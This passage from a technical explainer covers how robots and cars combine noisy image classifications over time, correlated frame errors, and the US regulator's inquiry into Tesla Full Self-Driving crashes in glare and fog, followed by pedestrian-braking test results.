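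With ten patterns and an average of 4.9 detected photons in total, the system was right 73% of the time. With 32 patterns and 17 photons, it was right 82% of the time. At 4.9 photons, the accuracy over the 200 pictures varied from one reading to the next with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, which allows a rough estimate of how often single pictures changed. If p_i is the chance of a right answer for picture i and the readings are independent, then

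variance of the accuracy = (average of p_i · (1 − p_i)) / 200

This puts the average of p_i · (1 − p_i) at about 0.10. It would be 0.20 if every picture had the same 73% chance. About half of the variation in right and wrong answers therefore comes from photon noise, and the other half from differences in difficulty between pictures. The chance that one of two readings of a picture is right and the other wrong is twice 0.10, or about 20%.

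With ten patterns, adding up five readings before classifying raised accuracy from 73.2% to 78.9%. Repetition doesn't quickly remove most of the remaining errors, such as confusing a coat with a pullover. New patterns helped more than repeated ones. Reading 16 patterns twice gave 80.5% accuracy, while reading 32 different patterns once gave 82.1%.

Ma and colleagues also simulated an ordinary camera photographing the same clothes, with shot noise as the only noise. The mutual information between picture and label fell rapidly once the camera detected fewer than about 10,000 to 100,000 photons per frame. Each picture has 784 pixels, so this is about 13 to 130 photons per pixel, or a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 4 to 11. At 1,000 photons per frame, people find it hard to tell a pullover from a shirt, and at 10 photons only scattered dots remain. A real camera would do worse because it also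 has read noise.

The photon thresholds apply to small, centred pictures of ten kinds of clothing, and larger pictures or finer distinctions between classes could need more light. In simulations, accuracy with patterned light was highest near the light level used in training and fell when the light was weaker or stronger, so the method isn't a general remedy for darkness. The experimental version also requires controlled illumination and patterns shown one after another, which isn't possible when photographing a moving animal in daylight.

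## Robots that combine noisy classifications over time

A robot that drives past an object can photograph it many times, and its classifier will return slightly different class probabilities for each picture. The robot's software can treat these probabilities as noisy measurements of the object's true class, which does not change. It could combine them by choosing the label that ranks first in the most pictures or by averaging the probabilities, but most systems multiply them, which follows from Bayes' rule for updating a probability with new evidence.

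Let P_k be the combined probability of class k after the frames so far, b_k the classifier's probability for that class in the next frame, and π_k the share of class k in the training pictures. The update is

new P_k = C · P_k · b_k / π_k

where the constant C makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Dividing by π_k avoids counting the training shares again with every frame. If 90% of the training pictures show deer, a classifier may return 0.9 for deer when the frame is completely black. Such a frame contains no information, and the division correctly leaves the combined probabilities unchanged.

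If all classes were equally common in training, the update multiplies the class probabilities. For the three frames of the deer in the first section, this gives 0.58 for deer, 0.39 for dog and 0.03 for fox, while the plain average was 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding margins, so one frame with very high confidence can outweigh several with low confidence, whereas in a vote each frame counts the same.

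*Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey of robots that build labelled 3D maps, calls this update the dominant method for detailed maps. The robot stores a list of class probabilities for each small block of space and updates the list whenever the camera sees that block again.

### Frames that share their errors

The update assumes that, given the object's class, the errors in different frames are independent. Feldman and Indelman, in *Towards Robust Autonomous Semantic Perception*, call this assumption common but usually false. If ten independent frames each give odds of 3 to 1 for deer over dog, the combined odds are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. If the frames are effectively copies of one another, the correct odds are still 3 to 1.

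Most sequences lie between these extremes. If the margins in every pair of frames have a correlation of ρ, then N frames contain as much information as

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This effective sample size comes from the same formula for the variance of an average that an earlier section applied to neighbouring pixels. For N = 10 and ρ = 0.8 it is 10/8.2, or 1.22. If the margins also follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance for both classes, the correct odds are 3^1.22, or 3.8 to 1.

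| Correlation ρ | Effective number of frames | Odds after 10 frames | Limit with more frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59,049 to 1 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 51 to 1 | 243 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Even a modest correlation limits how much a robot can learn, however many pictures of the same kind it takes. A single value of ρ is a simplification, since frames taken seconds apart usually have more in common than frames taken minutes apart.

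Multiplying the odds from dependent frames as if they were independent is most dangerous when the classifications are wrong. In an earlier example, fog gave a deer a typical margin of −2, so the classifier favoured dog with a belief of 0.88. Adding ten such margins gives −20, or odds of about 485 million to 1 for dog. Allowing for the correlation would keep the odds near 7 to 1. The robot would still wrongly favour dog, but a clear close-up view could correct it.

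Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) explain in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* why detector outputs depend on each other. The outputs are independent only if both the object and its surroundings are known, and a robot rarely knows the surroundings in enough detail. If the robot and the scene both stand still, a few images give nearly all the available information.

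Their remedy is to treat each new output as a mixture of a fresh measurement and a repeat of an old one. In the simpler of two versions, the weight α of the fresh part grows with the distance d from the nearest earlier viewpoint. It is d divided by 3 metres, up to a maximum of 1. The probability that a door is present is then multiplied by

α · [p(z | door) / p(z)] + (1 − α)

where z is the detector's output. Suppose the robot considers a door as likely as not, and an output is three times as probable with a door as without one. If the robot has moved 3 metres since its last picture, the probability of a door rises from 50% to 75%. If it has moved 30 centimetres, α is 0.1 and the probability rises only to 52.5%. The second version learns from training data how quickly the dependence fades with distance.

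A planner uses this model to decide whether a better view is worth a detour. In a simulated building with two text signs and two objects that could be mistaken for signs, the planner found 72% of the real signs, and 93% of the signs it accepted were real. A planner that treated the outputs as independent found 43%, and 54% of those it accepted were real. This second planner took shorter paths, 23 metres instead of 34, because its confidence rose too soon.

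Other results were less clear. With only one sign, the two planners' scores were too close to tell apart in 20 runs. In a test with four doors, the simpler version found 76% of the doors but accepted more false ones than the rival, which found 66%. The rival also planned on a coarse grid, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation. Velez and colleagues also report better detection in trials with a real robot.

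### Learning how noisy each class is

The standard update would have another weakness even if the frames were independent. It gives a belief of 0.4 for deer the same weight whether the classifier usually returns 0.99 for images of deer or usually returns much lower values. Omidshafiei, Lopez and colleagues give each class its own noise level in *Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification* (2016).

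They describe the classifier's output with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible list of probabilities that sums to 1. For three classes, the density of a belief b when the true class is c is

L_c(b) = (θ_c + 1) · (θ_c + 2) · b_c^θ_c

A large θ_c means the classifier nearly always gives class c a probability close to 1. If θ_c is zero, all beliefs are equally likely. After every frame, the robot multiplies the combined probability of each class by L_c(b) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

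In one of their examples, the three values of θ are 1, 6 and 20. If these belong to deer, dog and fox, and a frame gives each animal a probability of one third, the standard update leaves the probabilities unchanged. In their model, the densities are 2 for deer, 0.077 for dog and about 0.0000001 for fox, so a single such frame raises the probability of deer from 33% to 96%. This is because the model expects a dog or a fox to produce a clearer answer.

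The program estimates the θ values from unlabelled outputs, using a random search that favours values that make those outputs likely. The model is hierarchical because all the θ values come from a shared distribution, which the program also estimates. If poor light makes several classes noisier than expected, the program also predicts noisier outputs for classes it has not yet seen in that light.

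Omidshafiei and colleagues compared their method with voting, averaging and the standard update in 2,000 simulated trials for each number of frames. Their method always identified the right class after 10 frames, while the others generally needed four to five times as many frames to match it. However, the simulation generated outputs with known values of θ, so the method's noise model matched the data, which gave it an advantage.

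They also ran the new method on a small four-rotor drone with a webcam, at about 13 frames per second. The classifier had been trained on 100 photographs each of a wheeled robot, a drone and a toy racing car, all taken in a well-lit room. During the test, a projector changed the lighting and background, and the camera's movement blurred the images. When the target was the drone on the floor, the classifier gave all three classes nearly equal probabilities. The standard update gave a high probability to the wheeled robot, which hardly changed when better light later produced clearer outputs. The new method gave the right answer after seven frames. The two methods performed almost identically on the other two objects.

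The test covered only three objects in one room and did not expose some of the formula's limits. Since θ can't be negative, the model can't represent a deer that looks more like a dog than a deer on average, as in the fog example. It also counts uncertain classifications as evidence for whichever class usually produces them. If the lens is covered and every frame gives one third to each animal, the program assigns more than 99% probability to a deer after two frames. The model still treats frames as independent.

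### Settled and unstable combined beliefs

A combined probability of 0.7 can be stable, or it can be the average of answers that differ wildly. Tchuiev and Indelman (2018), in *Inference over Distribution of Posterior Class Probabilities for Reliable Bayesian Classification*, separate the two cases by keeping a whole cloud of combined beliefs instead of one. For each new picture, the program does the following:

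1. It classifies the picture ten times with dropout (random units switched off), which gives ten slightly different beliefs.
2. It converts each belief into a likelihood for every class, using Dirichlet distributions fitted beforehand to other pictures of those classes.
3. It multiplies each set of likelihoods by each combined belief that it kept from the previous picture.
4. It keeps a random selection of 100 of the results and discards the rest.

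The average of the cloud is the combined probability, and its spread measures how reliable that probability is. If all 100 values for deer lie between 0.65 and 0.75, the estimate is stable at about 0.7. If 70 values lie near 1 and 30 near 0, the average is still about 0.7, but the standard deviation is 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5. In that case, a slightly different network could have given the opposite answer with high confidence.

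The cloud usually shrinks when a new picture agrees with the earlier ones and grows when it conflicts with them. Without the random selection in step 4, the number of points would increase tenfold with each picture, and Tchuiev and Indelman ran this full version for only five pictures. The selected points gave similar results with much less computation.

The test on real images used ten pictures of a space heater, some with obstructions and some with artificial blur or coloured filters. The classifier had 1,000 classes, but the test used only the three with the highest average probability. The standard update settled on a wrong class. Adding the Dirichlet model but using only one output per picture made the result switch between the heater and another class. With the cloud of outputs for each picture, the heater was the most probable class from the second picture onwards, though the spread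 increased from the fourth because later pictures pointed to other classes.

This result comes from one object and relies on the simplifying assumption that the outputs were independent. Dropout varies the network, not the picture, so exogenous noise affects the result only through differences between the frames. In steady fog those differences are small, and if the network assigns high confidence to the wrong class, the outputs can cluster tightly around it.

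### Outputs that depend on the viewpoint

Some errors follow a pattern that a robot can learn. A mug looks like a bowl when its handle is out of sight, and Feldman and Indelman show that a classifier's most likely label for a desk is "chest" from certain directions. They used computer-rendered pictures to map the classifier's typical output at each position around a desk, and did the same for a chest and a crate. A robot that drives past an unknown object can then compare its sequence of outputs with each map. The labels "chest" from the left and "desk" from the front may together be strong evidence for a desk, even though they seem to conflict.

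This works only if the robot knows where it is. In one simulation, an error in the robot's estimated position misaligned the classifier's outputs with the map. The outputs from the first part of the drive then matched the chest better than the desk, so the program chose the wrong class.

In *Epistemic uncertainty aware semantic localization and mapping*, Tchuiev and Indelman (2023) estimate the positions of the robot and the objects together with the spread of possible class probabilities. Their model also predicts how much a network's outputs will vary from each viewpoint, which a planner can use to choose the next viewpoint. In simulations that used real indoor photographs, the method classified objects better than one that ignored the network's own uncertainty.

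When a robot estimates classes and positions together, its own position can affect what it concludes about every object. Those conclusions then depend on one another, so the robot has to consider combinations of classes. Ten objects with five possible classes each give 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations. Many programs keep only the most likely few. Lemberg and Indelman (2025), in *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models*, point out that this makes the remaining combinations look too certain. If the kept combinations have a total probability of 0.6, rescaling that total to 1 raises a probability of 0.3 to 0.5. The program also can't estimate the risk from a combination it has discarded.

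Their solution uses the fact that once all positions are fixed, the classes no longer depend on one another, so the sum over ten million combinations becomes a product of ten separate sums with five terms each. The program draws sample positions and calculates this product for each, which covers every combination of classes without listing them. In simulations, its estimates were about as accurate as those from an exhaustive calculation. The method needs a correct model of how outputs vary with viewpoint, and a model made in clear weather may not hold in rain.

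### Tying noise to named causes

Viewpoint is only one nuisance variable. Morilla-Cabello, Westheider and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Factors for Environmental Modeling in Robotic Active Perception*, add obstacles and lights behind the target. Each cause has a factor that is 1 when the cause is absent and larger when it is present. Multiplying the factors gives a cost Ψ for each viewpoint, and the update becomes

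new P_k = C · P_k · b_k^(1/Ψ)

A frame with a cost of 1 counts in full, so evidence that favours a bottle by 3 to 1 stays at 3 to 1. In the study's settings, a partly hidden target can raise the cost to as much as 4, which reduces the same evidence to 3^(1/4), or about 1.3 to 1. Strong light from behind can multiply the cost by up to 3, bringing it to as much as 12.

Near earlier viewpoints, a frame's weight is divided by a further factor of up to 4. If every earlier picture from the same spot adds its own factor of 4, successive frames have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which add up to at most about 1.33. That is close to the limit of 1.25 effective frames for a correlation of 0.8. But this factor fades within a few tens of centimetres, whereas the simpler model by Velez and colleagues discounts outputs from up to 3 metres away. Both distances would have to be measured again for a new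 classifier and place.

To make their simulation realistic, Morilla-Cabello and colleagues recorded a real detector's outputs while they moved an object in front of the target and a lamp behind it. They then built 50 random maps, each 10 metres square, with ten targets, ten obstacles and two lights. The simulated robot took 50 measurements in each map. Accounting for the effects of obstacles and lights raised the accuracy and the average probability of the correct class. The robot avoided bad viewpoints and gave less weight to the poor measurements it still took.

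The researchers also tried the method on a wheeled robot that had to decide whether a bottle stood at a known spot in a room with two obstacles and a strong lamp. The ordinary planner reached a probability of 0.62 after four viewpoints and then kept moving between two of them. The planner with the factors chose clear views and passed 0.99. The demonstration used one target, and the factors covered the same causes of error that the researchers had placed in the room. If a cause is missing from the list, such as a drop of water on the lens, the planner gives the resulting errors full weight.

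Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, proposes a systematic way to draw up that list. SET stands for self, environment and target: the robot with its camera, the surroundings, and the object it is looking for. One diagram lists possible sources of trouble under these headings. Another shows how sources combine into a factor such as glare, which may need sunlight (environment) to fall on the camera (self) and hide a car (target). A statistical model then estimates how much each factor reduces the chance of detection.

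The paper is a two-page proposal without experiments. It would be useful for replacing a vague safety claim with a specific one, such as a detection rate of 90% in heavy rain. An explicit list makes omissions easier to spot, but nobody can show that the list is complete in an open environment.

### Planning with unreliable beliefs

A robot classifies objects in order to act, and it may have to act while the classification is still uncertain. Engineers often describe this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in one of several states, which the robot can't observe directly, and each action may change the state and brings a reward or a penalty. The planner keeps a probability for every state and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

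Calculating those probabilities in the usual way requires knowing the probability of every possible picture in every state, which nobody can specify. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, use an image classifier instead. The planner predicts how its last action changed the state, then multiplies each state's predicted probability by the probability the classifier assigns to that state based on the new picture. The researchers prove that this gives the correct result if the classifier's probabilities are exact and all states are equally likely before any evidence arrives.

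For inexact classifiers, the paper offers two corrections based on a measure of uncertainty, u, that runs from 0 to 1. The threshold version ignores any picture whose u is above a limit, usually 0.1. The weighted version averages the classifier's probabilities, with weight 1 − u, and equal probabilities for all states, with weight u. It ignores the picture once u reaches 0.5. With two possible states, if the classifier gives a green traffic light a probability of 0.9 and u is 0.3, the planner uses 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78.

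The table shows average rewards (higher is better) in two simulated tasks. In one, a car must cross a junction when the light is green and no ambulance is coming. In the other, a robot finds its way around a board whose squares each show a photograph of a different kind of flower.

| Planner | Junction | Flower board |
|---|---|---|
| Told what each picture shows | −3.32 | 57.8 |
| Classifier's belief, uncorrected | −3.57 | 56.6 |
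| Weighted version | −4.11 | 56.5 |
| Threshold version | −4.47 | 52.3 |
| Latest picture only, no memory | −3.41 | 45.1 |
| Pictures ignored | −15.4 | 24.3 |

Memory helped most on the flower board, where the classifier was less accurate and the planner could use earlier positions to correct mistakes. The corrections did not help on clean pictures.

Schäfers and colleagues then replaced some of the pictures with pure noise or with noisy versions that the classifier labelled correctly only about 40% of the time. On the flower board and in a third task, using the classifier remained better than ignoring the pictures until almost all of them were noisy. Performance fell further at the junction because the classifier was often confident and wrong about noisy traffic lights, so u stayed low and the corrections missed these errors. A stricter threshold helped there when noise was common, but it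 did harm on the flower board because a belief divided among a few similar flowers still ruled out most of the squares.

The experiment corrupted randomly chosen frames, so one bad frame did not make the next more likely to be bad. Fog or a dirty lens would corrupt a whole run of frames in the same way, and a planner that multiplies the class probabilities from those frames would assign a high probability to the wrong class if they shared the same error.

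*Language as a Sensor* (2026) describes a similar failure in a robot that combined camera images with spoken or written hints about where an object was. Overconfident interpretations of the hints made the robot's estimates worse than if it had ignored language altogether. *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (2026) proposes using the robot's own measurements of shape and position to recalibrate the classifier. Earlier mapping systems averaged labels to reduce noise, but did not test them against such independent evidence.

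### When to look again

A robot can also postpone an uncertain decision and collect more evidence. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) compares three decision rules in a simulation of 50 animals that search for food among 20 motionless predators. Each animal receives a noisy label, "food" or "predator", and a second noisy signal, and combines them with Bayes' rule. Under the "blind" rule, the animal acts on the more likely answer. Under the "skeptical" rule, it acts only when one answer has a probability above 65%. Under the "verify" rule, it spends energy on another, more accurate observation whenever neither answer reaches 65%.

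When at most 10% of the labels were wrong, animals under all three rules survived for about 700 of the 750 time steps. The blind animals lasted about 650 steps at 20% but only 200 at 50%, mostly because they walked up to predators. Animals that looked again survived longest at every noise level. More of their deaths were from starvation, since each look used time and energy, but they ate more on average when noise was high.

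In a harder version, predators were mislabeled as food 1.5 times as often as the stated error rate. At the highest setting, three out of four predators were mislabeled, and the skeptical rule did little better than the blind one because a threshold helps little when the errors are all in the same direction.

The simulation used the same 65% threshold for every decision, although missing a meal is far less harmful than dying. Approaching at 65% makes sense only if the harm from a wrong approach is less than 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, times the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the animal should wait for 99%. The simulation includes no images or learning, and it is built so that a second look is always better than the first.

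A real robot has no guarantee that its pictures are independent. Suppose its first picture favours a clear road by 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and a second picture does the same. If the pictures are independent, the probability rises to 90%. If their correlation is 0.8, it rises only to 77%, and taking more pictures from the same spot would never raise it to 80%. To reach 80%, the robot would have to move, change its camera settings as in the Lens experiments, or use another sensor.

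## Evidence from deployed systems: cars and face recognition

Cars and police computers run image classifiers outside controlled experiments, so their failures come from real fog, glare and cameras. But investigators usually learn of these failures only after a crash or a wrongful arrest, and then have to work out what the camera recorded. The most detailed public record of such failures concerns Tesla.

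### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it uses only cameras to sense the road. In October 2024 the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had entered an area of poor visibility, due to conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, with FSD switched on. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

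NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) limits the inquiry to poor visibility conditions that the car can't clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness might not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes as a required step before a recall. By then the number of crashes had risen to nine, with one death and one injury, and the number of cars covered had grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. The alleged fault had changed from the system not reacting properly to poor visibility, in 2024, to its degradation detection software not detecting poor visibility and warning the driver.

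NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closes the first phase, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no warning until immediately before impact, or both. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD again failed to detect the conditions or warned late. In each of these additional crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

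Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This doesn't mean it would have prevented them, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver has time to act on it. The analysis also implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opens the engineering analysis, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated version and adds six recent incidents for review.

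### How a degradation detector works, and how it fails

A degradation detector is a second classifier. It receives the same picture x as the first, but instead of naming objects it calculates a score q(x) for whether the picture is good enough to drive by. The software warns the driver or hands back control when

q(x) < τ

where τ is a threshold set by the engineers. A higher τ catches more bad pictures and also sets off more false alarms.

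False alarms are a serious problem because good pictures are much more common than bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cameras are impaired in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and that the detector catches 90% of the impaired minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it would give 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them. Lowering τ or making the warning less intrusive would annoy drivers less but could leave them unaware of a real problem.

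Tesla made at least one change in that direction in 2024, when it changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

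The detector would be a strong safeguard if its errors were independent of the first classifier's. If the classifier misses a vehicle in 10% of foggy scenes and the detector independently misses 10% of bad pictures, both fail in 1% of those scenes. But if the detector misses 80% of the pictures on which the classifier fails, both fail in 8% of the scenes, and the detector hardly helps.

There are several reasons to expect the object detector and the degradation detector to fail together. Both depend on the same camera. A saturated patch of glare can look like a clean white wall, and thick fog can make a road with a stopped lorry look like an empty road on a grey day. Engineers may also have few pictures of dust storms for training either network. The correct output for the degradation detector is also hard to define, because one picture can be good enough to show a lorry 50 metres away but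 not a pedestrian at the same distance. The additional crashes in Tesla's replies fit this pattern, since the system missed the vehicle ahead and either missed the degradation or warned too late.

NHTSA's letter names two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, the agency asked for the threshold, the counts of right and wrong decisions, the number of training examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten random examples of every condition that triggers it. With those numbers, the agency could calculate the rates in the examples above for the real system.

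Timing matters as much as accuracy. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) covers 45 metres during a driver's 1.5-second reaction time, then needs another 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A warning about a stationary obstacle therefore has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would hit it. NHTSA asked Tesla for four related intervals: from when an obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged, from first detection until the alert, and from the alert until the system disengages.

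### How far the cameras can classify

Request 8 is the most useful for estimating the effect of fog and glare. NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, the greatest distance at which it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. It asked for each figure in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with measurements such as visibility or fog density where these apply. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from that in clear air.

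The answers would connect the physics of fog with the safe speed of a car. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car that travels at v metres per second needs a distance of

1.5v + v²/14

metres to stop. If the system could classify a stationary vehicle 120 metres away in clear air, a car could travel at up to 32 metres per second (71 miles per hour) and still stop in time. If fog halved that distance to 60 metres, the limit would be 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour). These distances are invented, and the real ones are not public. Even a real maximum would need a success rate attached to it, because accuracy falls gradually with distance.

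Tesla's public statements describe few such limits. NHTSA's letter quotes a company post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asked Tesla whether each post is accurate and whether it implies that the system can do more than it actually can.

### Tesla's replies and the case for cameras alone

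Tesla's answers to NHTSA are mostly secret. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), sent with its first reply, asks the agency to keep the marked information confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that the documents describe how FSD works in poor visibility and how the company investigates crashes. It said competitors could use them to improve their own cars and "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) reports that a later reply has no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) makes similar arguments about data on eight more crash reports.

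Tesla's technical defence is known mainly from public remarks. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this would eliminate the degradation caused by glare. If this means the network receives raw sensor values instead of a processed picture, it could preserve detail that the processing discards, but it could not undo saturation or the extra shot noise from stray light. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update to the detection system or which cars had it, and in July the agency asked for the test results on photon counting.

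Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in 2021 and introduced the first degradation detector at the same time. Musk's argument for removing radar was about conflicting evidence. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with ordinary radar. He accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, a trade site that is often critical of Tesla, replied that such radars were already on sale, and reports that he didn't respond to that point.

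A simple calculation shows when each side would be right. Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to a vehicle, with independent errors of variance c² and r². The best weighted average of the two has a variance of

c²r² / (c² + r²)

which is always smaller than c² or r² alone. A second sensor therefore can't do harm if the software knows how far to trust each one. But a plain average has a variance of (c² + r²)/4, which is worse than the camera alone whenever r² is more than three times c². If the camera's typical error is 1 metre and the radar's is 2, the plain average has an error of 1.1 metres, so adding the radar makes the estimate slightly worse. In fog, the camera's error might grow to 4 metres while the radar's stays at 2, because radar waves are much longer than fog droplets are wide and pass through them easily. The plain average then has an error of 2.2 metres, nearly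 half the camera's.

Musk's claim could thus hold for most driving and fail in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating. The calculation leaves out radar's main weakness, which is that low-resolution radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a road sign. This confusion can cause needless braking, which an error in metres does not measure. Radar would still give the degradation detector evidence from outside the image, which it currently lacks. If the radar detects an object where the cameras detect none, the disagreement is a reason to slow down.

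During the first phase, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency called it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess because the document has not been published.

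Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those about the nine crashes, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". The answers about classification distances and the detector's error counts were still due on August 12. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the inquiry.

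### What the crash records leave out

Calculating the risk from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars requires knowing how far the cars drove in glare, fog and dust with FSD on. The rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles if they drove 10 million miles in those conditions, but 0.009 if they drove a billion. A comparison with human drivers would also need the crash rate for human drivers in the same weather. NHTSA asked Tesla for its mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not include the mileage needed to calculate the rate.

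Driver supervision also hides failures, because crash records count only those that the driver didn't correct in time. Nine crashes could result from 90 failures if drivers correct 90% of them, or from 900 failures if they correct 99%. The label-change probability from the earlier sections concerns how often the classifier fails, whether or not a driver corrects the failure.

The crash record is also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA opened a separate audit because Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). In an earlier analysis of 956 crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, NHTSA set aside 131, about one in seven, as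 indeterminate. Some public reports are also redacted, including a filing on a fatal crash in Missouri that confirms driver assistance was on (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*).

Almost any driving system could also look safe if people used it on good roads in good weather and switched it off when conditions got worse. In a June letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) said that Tesla's claims that FSD is far safer than human drivers rest on weak and misleading analysis, and that the federal data have dangerous gaps.

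Finally, the public record does not include the probabilities the classifier assigned at the time of a crash. Suppose a car hits a stopped lorry in fog. The classifier may have given "lorry" a probability of 0.45 and "clear road" 0.55, or it may have given "clear road" 0.99. In the first case, a slightly different frame could have produced the right answer, and a lower threshold for braking might have prevented the crash, but neither would have helped in the second. NHTSA asked for videos, data logs and reconstructions of what the driver's screen showed. These may show whether the system displayed an obstacle, but not what probability the classifier gave it.

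Engineers could recover the original classification by running the same network on the same images. They would need the original weights, which software updates replace, and the original sensor data. Compressed video is not an adequate substitute, because compression alone can change the label.

### Automatic braking in the dark

*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (Jessica Cicchino, 2022) avoids some of these gaps. The study, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compares pedestrian crashes involving cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians, using models on which it was optional. Automatic braking relies on a camera, often with radar, to recognise a person in the road.

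Cicchino did not have the mileage either, so she measured pedestrian crashes in two other ways. One was per year of insurance. The other was relative to crashes of a kind that the system can't affect, which stand in for how much the cars were driven. If cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of these other crashes, and cars with the system have 73, then the ratio is 0.73 and the system appears to reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%.

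The two methods gave reductions of 25% to 27% in all pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% in those with injuries. The benefit depended on the light:

| Light | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lighting | 33% lower |
| Dark, without street lighting | No difference found |

The system apparently kept its full benefit under street lamps but not with headlights alone. However, the study compared crashes in scenes that differed in more than lighting. Unlit roads tend to have higher speed limits, and the system also showed no benefit at limits of 50 miles per hour or more, so some of the difference may come from speed. Finding no difference in a smaller group of crashes also doesn't prove the effect is zero.

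Track tests can hold the speed fixed. In 2022 IIHS began rating how well cars brake for pedestrians at night, using an adult dummy on an unlit track with the car's headlights on high or low beam. Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half got the lowest rating or no credit. Some cars passed, so darkness isn't an insurmountable obstacle at these moderate speeds of up to 37 miles per hour.

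In a later test published in January 2025, IIHS varied the dummy's clothing and the road lighting. Three 2023 models approached at 25 miles per hour as the dummy crossed in black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket or reflective strips. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. Reflective clothing makes pedestrians much easier for human drivers to notice, but it did not reliably help the Honda and the Mazda avoid the dummy, and they often did not slow at all for a dummy wearing it.

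If only contrast mattered, the strips would have helped, since they stand out from a dark road. One possible explanation is that a few bright bands with darkness between them don't have the outline of a person, and that the training pictures included few people dressed this way. The strips also reflect the headlights almost straight back towards the car, which could saturate the camera and add to the effect. The test doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that the number of photons is a poor guide to whether a classifier will recognise an object, and that three cars on sale in the same year can respond very differently to the same noise.

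### Face recognition on poor images

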